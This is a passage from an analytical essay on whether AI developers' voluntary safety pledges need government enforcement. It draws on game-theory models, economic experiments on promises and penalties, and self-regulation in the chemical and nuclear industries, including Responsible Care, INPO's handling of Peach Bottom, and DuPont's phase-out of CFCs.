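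If *q* is the chance that the rival keeps its promise, keeping is worth 1 + 5*q* to a developer and breaking is worth 3 + 2*q*, so keeping is at least as good if *q* is at least 2/3. An expected penalty of 1 reduces the value of breaking to 2 + 2*q* and lowers that threshold to 1/3. Each developer knows that the other now needs less confidence to keep its promise, which is a reason to expect the other to keep it, so the state may never have to collect the fine. If the expected penalty is above 2, keeping is better whatever the rival does.

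In this version of the game, the strong form of the claim is false and the weak form is true. Developers that trust each other enough will keep the pledge without the state, and a small penalty will hold them to it even when they have considerable doubt about each other. Measures with no penalty can also help. A public signing ceremony that raises *q* from 0.6 to 0.7 makes keeping the pledge the better choice, whereas it would have no effect in the prisoner's dilemma.

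Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely, and each matches a number in the example:

- more trust that the other side will cooperate (*q*)
- a larger gain when both cooperate (the 6)
- less harm to a developer that cooperates alone (the 1)
- a smaller reward for exploiting a rival that cooperates (the 9 or the 5)
- a worse result when nobody cooperates (the 3)

Fines affect the last two, since they reduce what a developer earns by breaking its promise, whether or not its rival also breaks its own. Trust helps only if a developer would rather keep its promise when its rival does the same, which is not the case in the single-round prisoner's dilemma above.

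Repetition can bring that about. Askell and colleagues point out that a repeated prisoner's dilemma may resemble a "stag hunt", another name for an assurance game. With the original payoffs, a weight of 0.8 on the future and permanent retaliation, two developers that keep the pledge earn 30 points each in total. If one always breaks and the other starts by keeping, the breaker earns 21 and the keeper 13. Two constant breakers earn 15 each. Keeping is now the better choice if the rival is at least 18% likely to do the same. But it is also stable for both developers to break from the start, so repetition makes a lasting promise possible without guaranteeing one.

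### Which game do AI developers face?

The strong claim depends largely on what a lone breaker can expect to earn, and a shared danger can reduce that. Suppose that if one or both developers break the pledge, each loses 4 points on average, perhaps because an accident turns the public against AI. After subtracting this loss from the original payoffs, a lone breaker earns 5 and its rival earns −3. If both break, each earns −1. The developers are in an assurance game again, and each will keep the pledge if it sees at least a 2/3 chance that the other will too. If the shared loss is 11 points, a 1/5 chance is enough.

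However large the loss from an accident, a developer will keep its promise only if it has some confidence that its rival will too. If it expects its rival to break the promise, it will suffer the accident anyway, so it may as well break its own and take the 2 extra points. Tan derives a similar result and calls it the "cancellation effect". The leader and the follower both bear the expected loss from a misaligned AI, so that loss cancels out when a developer compares leading with following. For some values of the prize, developers race even though the expected value of racing is negative once the risk is included. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

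*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes closing the suicide region with a mechanism that developers would join voluntarily. A fund financed from the surplus of the race would pay for faster safety research. This could work in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma each developer would still prefer the other to join and pay.

Fudenberg and Koh give the danger more influence over what firms do. In their model a firm's profit grows at rate *α* as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate *β* as its rival's does, while *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. They measure the danger of racing by an effective rate of disaster and find two cutoffs:

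- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is stable and permanent pacing is not.
- Between that and (1 − *g*)*α*, both are stable, as in an assurance game.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is stable and constant racing is not.

With *α* at 2, *β* at 1 and *g* at one half, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Above the upper cutoff, a firm in the lead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, because doing so reduces the leader's own risk.

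When the danger is below the lower cutoff, both firms would rather race together than pace together, so they have no shared promise to break or to ask the state to enforce. The public might still want them to slow down, since the firms in this model count only their own lost profits and ignore everybody else's losses. But a government that stepped in would be imposing a rule on both firms against their wishes, rather than enforcing a promise between them.

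*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) concludes that a voluntary pledge to keep a common pace would not hold. In its model, three labs compete for a commercial prize, and each bears only a third of the danger its speed adds. Under a common rule for all three, another month of delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the total hazard by 0.25 percentage points, but a racing lab would need a reduction of 8.3 points. In the main scenario, racing labs get through the dangerous period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, compared with 69 months and a 6% chance under the common rule.

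Gan presents these figures as an illustration, not as forecasts. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the strength of the commercial contest so that the labs race at the assumed speed. Each lab also chooses one constant share of computing power for research, so none can retaliate later. Retaliation is the mechanism that makes pacing possible in Fudenberg and Koh's model, so its absence from Gan's probably explains much of the disagreement between the two papers.

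When a government enforces one promise, it can push labs to compete harder in areas the promise doesn't cover. Gan finds that if a rule makes every lab spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the labs raise capability research from 50% to 75%, at the expense of their customers. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%, still far above what it would be if the labs kept to a common pace.

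Nobody outside the companies knows the real payoffs, and the companies may not know them either. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of this research, notes that existing models mostly assume an arms race or a winner-take-all market, although the market might support several successful systems. If it does, the reward for breaking the promise alone is likely to be closer to 5 than to 9. The reward may also differ between companies. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who were behind in a laboratory race chose the unsafe option more often, so a leader could be in an assurance game while the company chasing it is not.

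### Voluntary to sign, costly to break

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, studied an alternative to both pledges without penalties and rules for everyone, in which developers choose whether to make a promise but are penalized if they break it. In their model, developers race for a large prize. Skipping safety steps saves money and speeds up development, but may cause a setback that wipes out all of the risk-taker's gains.

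If skipping makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the results depend on the risk of a setback as follows:

- Above 78%, developers tend to choose safety without any intervention.
- Between 33% and 78%, they would do better as a group if everyone were safe, but unsafe development spreads.
- Below 33%, even the group does better by taking the risk.

Punishing all unsafe development can help in the middle range, but in the lowest range it discourages risks worth taking. A regulator may not know which range applies, particularly when the technology is new.

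Han and colleagues therefore let pairs of developers decide whether to sign a safety pledge. Those who signed and cheated faced punishment from the betrayed partner or an outside institution, while those who openly refused to sign did not. The researchers simulated a population of 100 players who tended to copy whichever strategies did well. In the lower part of the middle range, the most successful strategy was to sign, keep the pledge if the partner also signed, punish cheats, and skip safety if the partner refused. Unsafe behavior was less common there than under punishment alone, and players still took the worthwhile risks in the lowest range. But if punishment was weak, some players signed and cheated.

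This supports letting a company write its own pledge and having the state enforce it. Every successful pledge in the simulations had a sanction behind it, so the results don't show that promises last without enforcement. The version in which partners punish each other comes closest to a world without the state, but it requires one developer to slow another down, and it is hard to see how an AI company would do that lawfully. Han and colleagues suggest damaging the cheat's reputation. They also say that legal contracts could secure the agreements, but contracts need courts, so they also depend on the state.

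In this model, a setback hurts only the developer that took the risk, so the finding that everyone gains from risk-taking when the risk is below 33% doesn't apply to an AI accident that kills bystanders.

### Promises under the threat of a law

A legislature can influence a company's promises before it passes a law. Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modeled a pollution regulator that offers a company a voluntary agreement while legislation remains possible. If a law would cost the company 4 points and has a 50% chance of passing, the company will accept any agreement that costs it up to 2. How close the agreement comes to that limit depends on each side's bargaining power. The weaker the threat of legislation, the less the company will agree to do. The agreement can be better or worse for the environment than legislation would have been.

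When several companies are involved, the threatened law usually applies to all of them. Suppose that if either developer breaks the testing pledge, a law follows that lowers each one's payoff by 4 points on average. The arithmetic is the same as for the shared accident. Starting from the original payoffs, each developer keeps the pledge only if it is at least 2/3 sure that its rival will too. An expected fine of slightly more than 3 points on only the developer that breaks the pledge makes keeping it the better choice, whatever the developers believe about each other. The threat of a general law is less effective because the law also punishes the developer that kept its word.

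Each company has a reason to leave the effort to others, but Na Li Dawson and Kathleen Segerson (2008) showed in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* that a voluntary agreement can still work. In their model, the government sets a pollution target for a whole industry and threatens to tax every company if the industry misses it. Some companies do nothing, but enough others may still take part to meet the target, because each participant knows that dropping out would make the industry miss it and trigger the tax.

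This may not carry over well to AI. Pollution adds up, so one company's extra reduction can make up for another's failure. But extra testing at one AI developer does nothing to make a rival's dangerous model safer. A shared industry target would make more sense for something like joint funding of safety research.

John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, studied companies that regulate themselves to prevent a law. Suppose a strict law would be worth 10 points to citizens, but campaigning for it would take time and money worth 4. Their net gain would be 6, so companies can forestall the campaign with voluntary measures worth 6 to the citizens. The companies avoid a stricter law and the citizens are no worse off, so pre-empting legislation isn't necessarily a trick on the public, even if companies do it for selfish reasons.

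But this assumes that the voluntary measures stay in place. A factory that has installed a filter will probably keep it, but a developer can rewrite its safety framework. Suppose the developers cut their measures from 6 points to 3 after the campaign ends. The citizens will campaign again if a new campaign costs less than 7. Otherwise, the weaker measures will remain. Making a bill easy to revive may therefore do as much to hold developers to a voluntary promise as the wording of the promise does.

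These models also affect what counts as evidence for or against the strong form. If a promise lasts for years while a legislature is visibly ready to act, the prospect of a law may be part of the reason, even though no statute exists. The clearest test would be whether a promise survives commercial pressure after the government has credibly ruled out a law.

### A rival beyond the state's reach

Now suppose the state can fine only the home developer, because the other is in a country where it can't collect. With the original payoffs, a single round and an expected penalty of 3, the home developer keeps its pledge and earns 1, while the foreign developer breaks its pledge and earns 9. Without the law, each would have earned 3. The law prevents one of the two breaches, which may benefit the public, but the home developer would gain 2 points by moving abroad. Askell and colleagues warned in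 2019 that AI companies can generally relocate easily, so national rules might lead countries to compete for them with laxer regulation. The data centers that companies have built since then probably make moving harder.

Gan's model also suggests that a rule covering only some labs achieves little. When one lab slows to the common pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets a fraction of the safety that a rule for everyone would bring. If the prize is small compared with what every surviving lab keeps, rivals may even speed up when one lab slows slightly.

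A law that covers only one developer can do more damage in repeated play. Without the law, two developers that put a weight of at least 0.5 on the future could hold each other to their pledges by threatening to retaliate. But a home developer that faces an expected penalty above 2 will keep its pledge even if its foreign rival breaks its own, so the rival can earn 9 in every round without retaliation. The law therefore undoes a promise that would have been stable without it, which is a counterexample to the weak form of the claim, at least where enforcement reaches only one side.

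Releasing the home developer from its duty once the foreign developer has broken the pledge would restore the threat of retaliation. This resembles the escape clauses that METR and Karnofsky allowed in company safety policies, but here a government could decide whether the pledge had been broken, and it has less reason than the company to see a breach where there is none.

In the assurance game, enforcing the pledge against one developer is enough to make both keep it. If a lone breaker's payoff is 5 and the home developer faces an expected penalty above 2, the foreign developer can be sure that its rival will keep the pledge. The foreign developer then earns 6 by keeping the pledge and 5 by breaking it, so it keeps it too, although no regulator can penalize it. A country in this position could safely start enforcing before the other country does.

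Whether countries are in this position depends partly on how much racing improves their chance of winning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In its model, a country that races while its rival pauses accepts a safety level of 0.85 instead of 1 and becomes more likely to win. How much more likely depends on a parameter for technological uncertainty. If two countries are evenly matched and the parameter is 0.15, racing while the other pauses raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 73%. If the parameter is 0.6, the same loss of safety raises that chance only to 56%.

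## Experiments on promises with and without penalties

Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that "covenants, without the sword, are but words", which is close to the strong form of the claim. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested the idea in games played for real money, comparing groups that could make agreements, groups whose members could fine each other, and groups that could do both.

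### Talk, fines and both together

In each session, eight students had tokens to invest in a shared pool, which stood for a resource like a fishing ground. A token kept out of the pool earned a safe 5 cents. Tokens in the pool could earn more, but the return on each fell as the group put more in. The group did best with 36 tokens in the pool, when each of those tokens earned 14 cents. Players who care only about their own earnings should end up putting in 64 tokens in total. At that level, each token in the pool earned 7 cents, and the group made about 40% of the most it could have made above the safe return.

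*Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom 1998) summarizes these sessions and some related ones. When each student had 10 tokens and nobody could talk, groups earned 37% of the maximum, roughly what the theory predicts. Other groups, which met face to face before every round, earned close to 100% and broke their agreements in only 19 of 368 decisions (5%), although nobody could enforce them.

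With 25 tokens each, players could cheat on a larger scale, and they did so more often:

| Rules (25 tokens each) | Share of maximum earnings | Decisions that broke the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | −3% | no agreement |
| Talk before every round, no fines | 62% | 13% |
| Fines, no talk | 39%, but fees and fines used up the gain | no agreement |
| One talk, then fines | 85%, or 69% after fees and fines | not reported |
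| Groups that agreed on their own fines | 93% | 4% |
| Groups that declined to do so | 56% | 42% |

A player could pay a fee of 5 to 20 cents to fine another player 10 to 80 cents. A purely selfish player would never pay, because everyone shares the benefit of disciplining a cheat. Many players paid anyway, and a few who had been fined retaliated against people they only suspected of fining them.

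Fines did much more good once players had agreed on what to do. But groups earned 69% with one conversation plus fines, only slightly more than the 62% from regular conversation alone. In the talking sessions, players learned after each round how much the group had invested but not who had invested too much. They scolded the unknown offender, and Ostrom reports that the scolding often worked.

Groups that set their own fines got the best results. Four of six groups did this, and the two that declined did far worse. But the groups chose for themselves whether to have fines, so the four may have been more cooperative to begin with.

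Later experiments provide more support for agreements than for penalties. Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, used a similar shared resource and found that letting players punish each other raised neither cooperation nor earnings, whether or not they could also make agreements. Agreements worked significantly better. Ostrom also took part in an experiment in which players collected tokens in a computerized landscape. Its main result, reported in *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010), was that communication worked better than penalties.

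Taken literally, the strong form fails in the laboratory, because strangers kept most of their promises without a state or even a fine. But the damage from the remaining breaches depends on what was promised. If each of eight players independently breaks an agreement 13% of the time, at least one of them breaks it in 67% of rounds. At 4%, the rate in the best groups, at least one breaks it in 28% of rounds. A fishing ground can survive breaches that frequent, but a shared promise to hold back a dangerous model might fail, because one release can be enough to do the harm.

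The sessions with fines are also weaker evidence for self-government than they seem, because players decided whom to fine but the experimenters took the money. AI companies cannot force each other to pay fines, so these results show what an enforcer adds to an agreement among rivals.

### Who should do the punishing

Everyone in a group benefits when somebody punishes a cheat, so everyone would prefer that somebody else did it. In *The Provision of a Sanctioning System as a Public Good*, Toshio Yamagishi (1986) tested whether people would pay for punishment in advance. Players in groups of four decided how much money to give to the group, and then how much to put into a fund that penalized whoever had given least. People who trusted others less contributed more to the fund. When Yamagishi repeated the experiment with 48 groups of four in North America, the main findings held, although the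 Americans cooperated more than the Japanese players had without a sanctioning system.

This suggests that rivals may ask for enforcement because they want everyone to keep the promise, including themselves, but doubt that the others will. The companies' calls for regulation fit this explanation, though they also fit the less flattering ones.

In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions*, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach (2006) let people choose between a community where they could reward and punish each other and one where they couldn't. Each member of a 12-person group made this choice in each of 30 rounds, then had 20 tokens to keep or contribute. The experimenters multiplied each community's contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among its members. In the community with sanctions, spending one token on punishment took three from the target.

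At first, 63% of the 84 participants chose the community without sanctions. In the early rounds, its members earned about 43 tokens a round, compared with 37 in the community with sanctions. After round five, they earned 41, compared with 47 in the community with sanctions. By the last round, 93% of participants had chosen sanctions. They contributed an average of 19.3 tokens, while the few people in the community without sanctions contributed 3.2.

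*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities. The result passed every test in five cities. In Oxford only 64% of participants ended up choosing sanctions, and in Oxford and Warsaw the sanctioning communities didn't earn significantly more in the final round. The early losses appeared in all seven cities, so a new enforcement regime may look like a failure at first even if it will eventually work.

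In this experiment, only the members of a community shared what it produced. But if California's rules prevent an AI disaster, a developer in Texas or China benefits too, without paying for compliance. The experiment therefore doesn't show that companies would move towards strict jurisdictions rather than away from them.

Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, included this problem in their experiment. Four players received 20 points each in each of 20 rounds, and every point contributed gave each of the four players 0.4 points. Before contributing, they could volunteer for an organization that committed its members to contribute everything. The organization cost 2 points to run and formed only if every volunteer then confirmed.

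If three players volunteered, each would earn about 23.3 points by going ahead, compared with 20 if nobody contributed. But the fourth player would keep 20 points and collect 24 more from the others' contributions. The three volunteers refused to go ahead 77% of the time, although doing so would usually have earned them more. When all four volunteered, each stood to earn 31.5 points, and they went ahead 69% of the time. In a second version, where each contributed point gave every player 0.65 points, three volunteers went ahead 37% of the time and four did so 91% of the time. Groups improved with practice, and by the final rounds between 70% and 100% of them had an organization.

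Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the refusals mainly to a dislike of unfairness. If AI executives feel the same way, a few companies may refuse a binding agreement that leaves out one rival, even if they would be better off with it. A state can help before it punishes anyone, because it can bind the rival that didn't volunteer. The experiment doesn't test whether punishment deters, though, since members of an organization contributed automatically and couldn't cheat. Another version with free choices and real penalties gave similar results, but players learned more slowly.

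Players might also prefer to punish each other directly instead of paying somebody else to do it. *In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) notes that earlier experiments had found direct punishment worth its cost if people interact for long enough and the target can't take revenge. Rival AI companies can take revenge in many ways, such as suing or hiring away staff.

Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, gave eight groups of five players two ways to punish free-riders. In each round, a player could contribute €0.50 to a pool, free-ride by taking part without contributing, or sit out for a safe €0.40. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 3.1 and shared it among everyone taking part. After seeing the contributions, players could pay €0.50 to take €1 from a free-rider. Or they could pay €0.50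 beforehand for a "police" force, which took €1 from each free-rider for every player who had paid.

Players paid for the police and punished each other directly only sparingly as long as only free-riders faced punishment. Then the experimenters changed the rules so that players who contributed but didn't pay for punishment faced the same fines. In the last ten rounds, most members of a group paid for the police 87.5% of the time, and direct punishment almost disappeared.

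People therefore accepted a central enforcer, but only when they couldn't leave others to pay for it. A government solves this by taxing everyone, but an industry body that depends on voluntary dues can't. If all five players contributed and paid for the central enforcer, each earned €0.55 a round, compared with €1.05 if everyone contributed and nobody paid for punishment. Traulsen and colleagues chose these costs to see whether players would accept lower earnings in return for stability, so the loss is weak evidence of what real enforcement would cost.

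### Fines too small to deter

In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centers in Haifa where parents sometimes arrived late to collect their children. After four weeks of observation, six of the centers introduced a fine of 10 shekels, less than $3, for parents who were at least ten minutes late. Lateness roughly doubled at those centers over the following weeks and stayed high after they dropped the fine. It did not change at the four centers that never had a fine.

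One explanation is that parents stopped feeling guilty and treated the fine as the price of extra child care. Gneezy and Rustichini offer another, which may matter more for AI. Before the fine, parents didn't know what the center would do if they were often late. They learned from the fine that the worst consequence was quite mild. A statute with a low maximum penalty, such as SB 53 with its cap of $1 million per violation, could similarly replace a vague fear with a small, known cost.

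The centers never tried a larger fine, so the study doesn't show that fines generally backfire. Companies also differ from parents in that a developer's lawyers have probably estimated the cost of a breach before any legislature sets a fine, so there may be less guilt for the fine to displace. And a public finding that a company broke its safety promise could cost the company far more than the fine.

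Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld (2006) found that a mild penalty can work if the people it applies to have chosen it. In *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non-deterrent*, players in groups of three decided how much of 20 points to contribute, and each contributed point gave half a point to every member. Keeping everything left a player 10 points better off than contributing everything. Under a severe fine of 14 points, players contributed almost everything. A mild fine of 4 points raised contributions little when the experimenters imposed it, but contributions were much higher when the group had voted for it. The vote led players to expect the others to cooperate, and people who expected cooperation tended to cooperate themselves, as in an assurance game.

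Groups that vote for a fine probably contain more cooperative people, which could explain why they cooperate more. Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman (2010) tested this in *Institutions and Behavior*. Their players voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a cooperating partner, but a computer sometimes ignored the vote and decided at random. The fine still increased cooperation more when the players had chosen it themselves.

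A low statutory fine might therefore improve compliance more among developers that had publicly asked for the law than among those that had fought it. But the players in these experiments voted on a rule that would apply to them a few minutes later. A company can endorse a bill because it expects the bill to fail or to burden its rivals more than itself, and its rivals know this.

### From students to AI companies

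Participants in these laboratory experiments were mostly students, and the sums were small. In the study by Kosfeld and colleagues, people earned an average of €23.90 for about two hours. *Split or Steal?*, by Martijn van den Assem, Dennie van Dolder and Richard Thaler (2012), studied larger sums on a British game show in which two contestants talked and then secretly chose whether to share a jackpot or try to take all of it. The jackpots averaged over $20,000, and slightly more than half of the contestants chose to share. So large stakes don't eliminate cooperation, but a promise between AI developers that failed nearly half the time would be of little use.

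Organizations also seem to cooperate less readily than individuals. *Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut et al., 2003) reviewed 130 comparisons between individuals and groups in games like the prisoner's dilemma and found that groups were generally more competitive with each other than individuals were. A chief executive who answers to a board and investors is probably closer to the groups in those studies than to a student deciding alone.

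Players also received accurate reports of total investment after every round and, in the sessions with fines, of each player's choice. In *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (2010), Kristoffel Grechenig, Andreas Nicklisch and Christian Thöni gave players unreliable reports of each other's contributions. People still punished, and often punished the wrong person. When the reports were unreliable enough, punishment failed to produce high contributions and left groups worse off than if they had been unable to punish. This is a strong argument for letting evaluators inside AI companies before raising the penalties.

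Without an antitrust waiver, AI companies would take a legal risk by holding the kind of face-to-face meetings that greatly increased cooperation in Ostrom's experiments. If talking matters as much as these experiments suggest, a waiver could do more than a modest fine to get companies to keep some of their promises.

The repeated game is the hardest condition to transfer to AI development. A student who cheated in Ostrom's experiments gained some extra cents, and then the same eight people played again on the same terms. Cheats often went back to their promised investment after the others scolded them, but cheating had not given any of them a decisive lead, as it might give an AI developer.

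## What happened in other industries that policed themselves

The American chemical and nuclear power industries both made collective safety promises after disasters that hurt the reputations of companies not involved. Both industries had far more at stake than students in a laboratory experiment, and their promises lasted long enough for researchers to see who kept them.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

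In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most Americans didn't distinguish between chemical companies, and the share with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's main US trade association responded with Responsible Care, a program every member had to adopt. It had ten guiding principles and more than 100 management practices for things like preventing pollution and planning for emergencies.

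Each company set its own targets, as an AI developer does in its safety framework. The pollution code required members to keep reducing waste but didn't say by how much, so a company could meet it by using less office paper. Members graded themselves once a year. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did in the program's first decade. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law was part of the reason for this weak enforcement, since it often limits the penalties competitors can impose on each other.

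King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They could do this because the Environmental Protection Agency had required factories to report toxic emissions since 1987. The data covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies up to 1996, with 130 to 160 of the companies belonging to the program in any year. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with those expected of a plant of its size and line of business.

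The companies that joined were dirtier than average for their size and sector. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, but members, which had promised such cuts, improved more slowly after joining than non-members did. From 1990, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by almost 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than 2.

King and Lenox are more confident that the program didn't help than that it did harm. In one of their tests, which looked only at changes within each company, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully. And the program may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it, which then had to improve. If so, that benefit wouldn't show up in a comparison with non-members.

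Responsible Care has a better record on accidents. Data on 1,867 chemical companies from 1988 to 2001 suggest that it made accidents at members' plants less likely. One explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its own workers, whereas most of the harm from emissions falls on other people. This fits the game theory, in which companies need less enforcement to keep a promise if breaking it mainly hurts themselves. By the same reasoning, AI developers would need less enforcement to keep promises about securing model weights than promises about, say, biological weapons.

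### Adding outside inspectors

From 2005, Responsible Care required members to have an outside auditor certify that they were following it. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions from participating plants and others before and after the change, using data on 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. On average, certification had no statistically discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) made a similar comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and didn't find a significant effect either.

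These results don't rule out an effect, particularly on serious accidents, which are rare. But they are disappointing for anyone who hopes inspection alone will make companies keep their promises. The auditors certified management systems, and a company can have an orderly system for pursuing an unambitious target. Embedded evaluators who only check an AI developer against its own framework could likewise approve a developer whose framework is unambitious.

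### The nuclear operators' institute

The American nuclear industry also adopted outside inspection, with much better results by most accounts. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential panel recommended that the industry set up a body to raise its own standards, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Reactor operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that same year. By 2010, INPO was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every two years, as Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation* reported.

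*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994) was the first in-depth account of how this worked. INPO's inspection teams include experienced staff from other power companies, who are hard to fool. Each plant gets an overall rating from 1 (best) to 5, which INPO gives to the chief executive in private. At a yearly meeting, chief executives also see how their plants compare with all the others. The public doesn't see the ratings, but the industry's mutual insurer does, and a bad rating can raise a company's premiums. The book's title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident anywhere could close all of their plants.

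Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, is the best-known case of a company that resisted. We know a lot about it because the president of its owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company, gave a confidential letter from INPO to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors (Austin, 1988). In the letter, INPO's president, Zack Pate, recounted the history to a committee of the company's board.

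INPO's inspectors found declining performance in December 1984 and told the chief executive in person. They came back a year later, sooner than normal, and gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that its standards were "unacceptably low". The managers were defensive when they heard the results, so INPO sent another letter and then a follow-up team, and Pate met the two top executives privately in Philadelphia.

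The regulator was also concerned. In June 1986 the NRC fined the company $200,000 for violations caused by numerous operator errors, and in November its chairman met the company's chief executive. INPO had seen some improvement by then and raised its rating to 4.

Neither body had discovered the worst problem. According to Stello's *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (1988), the NRC received information in March 1987 that operators had left the control room unattended and slept on duty. The NRC checked the claims and ordered both reactors to shut down on 31 March. Witnesses told the company's own investigators that operators had played video games and that on one occasion everybody in the control room had been asleep.

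Even the shutdown didn't change the company's attitude at first. In its recovery plan of August 1987, the company mostly blamed the operators. INPO told the board committee that any improvements were unlikely to last unless corporate management changed, and in September it lowered the rating to 5 again. When INPO presented more criticisms in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why it was telling him about these problems when the company had just reorganized. In December the company at first refused to show INPO the records of its internal investigation.

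Pate sent his letter to the board committee on 11 January 1988. Austin resigned as president on 3 February, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019). In April the company submitted a comprehensive plan after what the NRC called "considerable prodding" from the agency and other outside organizations. Later that year the NRC imposed its largest civil penalty yet on a power company and, for the first time, fined individual operators.

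INPO had correctly identified the management problem more than two years before the shutdown, but its ratings, letters and visits did not fix it. The NRC could close the plant, but the company produced an adequate plan only after pressure from both bodies. Peach Bottom therefore supports the case for a backstop when a company is determined to resist. We can't tell from it how often peer pressure was enough at other plants, because companies that quietly improved after a bad rating left much less of a public record.

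We also can't measure INPO's overall effect the way King and Lenox measured Responsible Care's. Every American company that operated a nuclear plant joined, so there is no comparison group, and the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Rees considers the industry's self-regulation a surprising success. But he also describes the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and King and Lenox suspect that the NRC's presence explains much of the difference between the two programs. The arrangement has at least lasted, and INPO and the NRC jointly prepared *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), which the government submits under an international nuclear safety treaty.

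### Writing the rules or standing by

The chemical industry had a regulator too. The EPA wrote rules on emissions and could penalize companies that broke them, but it didn't enforce the Responsible Care codes. The NRC also wrote its own rules, and its formal grounds for closing Peach Bottom were violations of those rules, because INPO's higher standards had no legal force. But a power company that ignored INPO could expect scrutiny from the NRC. According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. A promise needs a regulator that will act on the failures it covers, because strict enforcement of other rules does little to back it up.

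*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied more directly what a regulator adds. It examined American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had reported their own violations to the EPA and committed to police themselves in return for lower penalties, and the study compared them with facilities that had made no such commitment. Facilities that had made the commitment were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to do so if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to follow through.

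The results on surveillance and on threats may differ because a company that volunteers under threat only wants the threat to go away, while regular inspections make it harder for any company to forget its promise. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace traditional enforcement. Their study is good evidence for the weak form of the claim but doesn't establish the strong form, since all of these facilities were already subject to federal law and the study compares more surveillance with less.

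A government can also turn the industry's promise into a rule. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) points out that Responsible Care had much in common with a section Congress added to the Clean Air Act in 1990. That section requires companies that handle hazardous chemicals to list them, work out how a catastrophic accident could happen, and write and carry out a plan to prevent one. The law covers companies outside the trade association, which Responsible Care could not cover, but each company still writes its own plan, as under SB 53.

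American film ratings are closer to a counterexample to the strong form of the claim that industry commitments need government enforcement. King and Lenox mention them as a case where an independent board does the judging. The major studios have submitted their films for rating since 1968, though no law requires it. But the studios wanted to avoid government censorship, and cinemas could refuse to show an unrated film, so a studio had little to gain by leaving. An AI developer that skips a safety test doesn't risk a similar loss of business unless its customers or cloud providers insist on the test.

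### DuPont and the ozone layer

Companies in other industries have also asked governments to bind their rivals. DuPont was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. After chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, DuPont publicly promised to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. It then spent about a decade opposing most regulation.

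In 1986 DuPont supported international limits on CFCs, and the following year governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which initially required them to halve production and consumption. In early March 1988 three US senators asked DuPont to keep its old promise to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed they were harmful. Its chairman refused, saying that the evidence didn't justify it. About three weeks later, after a scientific panel had reported that the ozone layer was already thinning, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs. For 13 years no one could enforce the promise, and DuPont decided what counted as reputable evidence.

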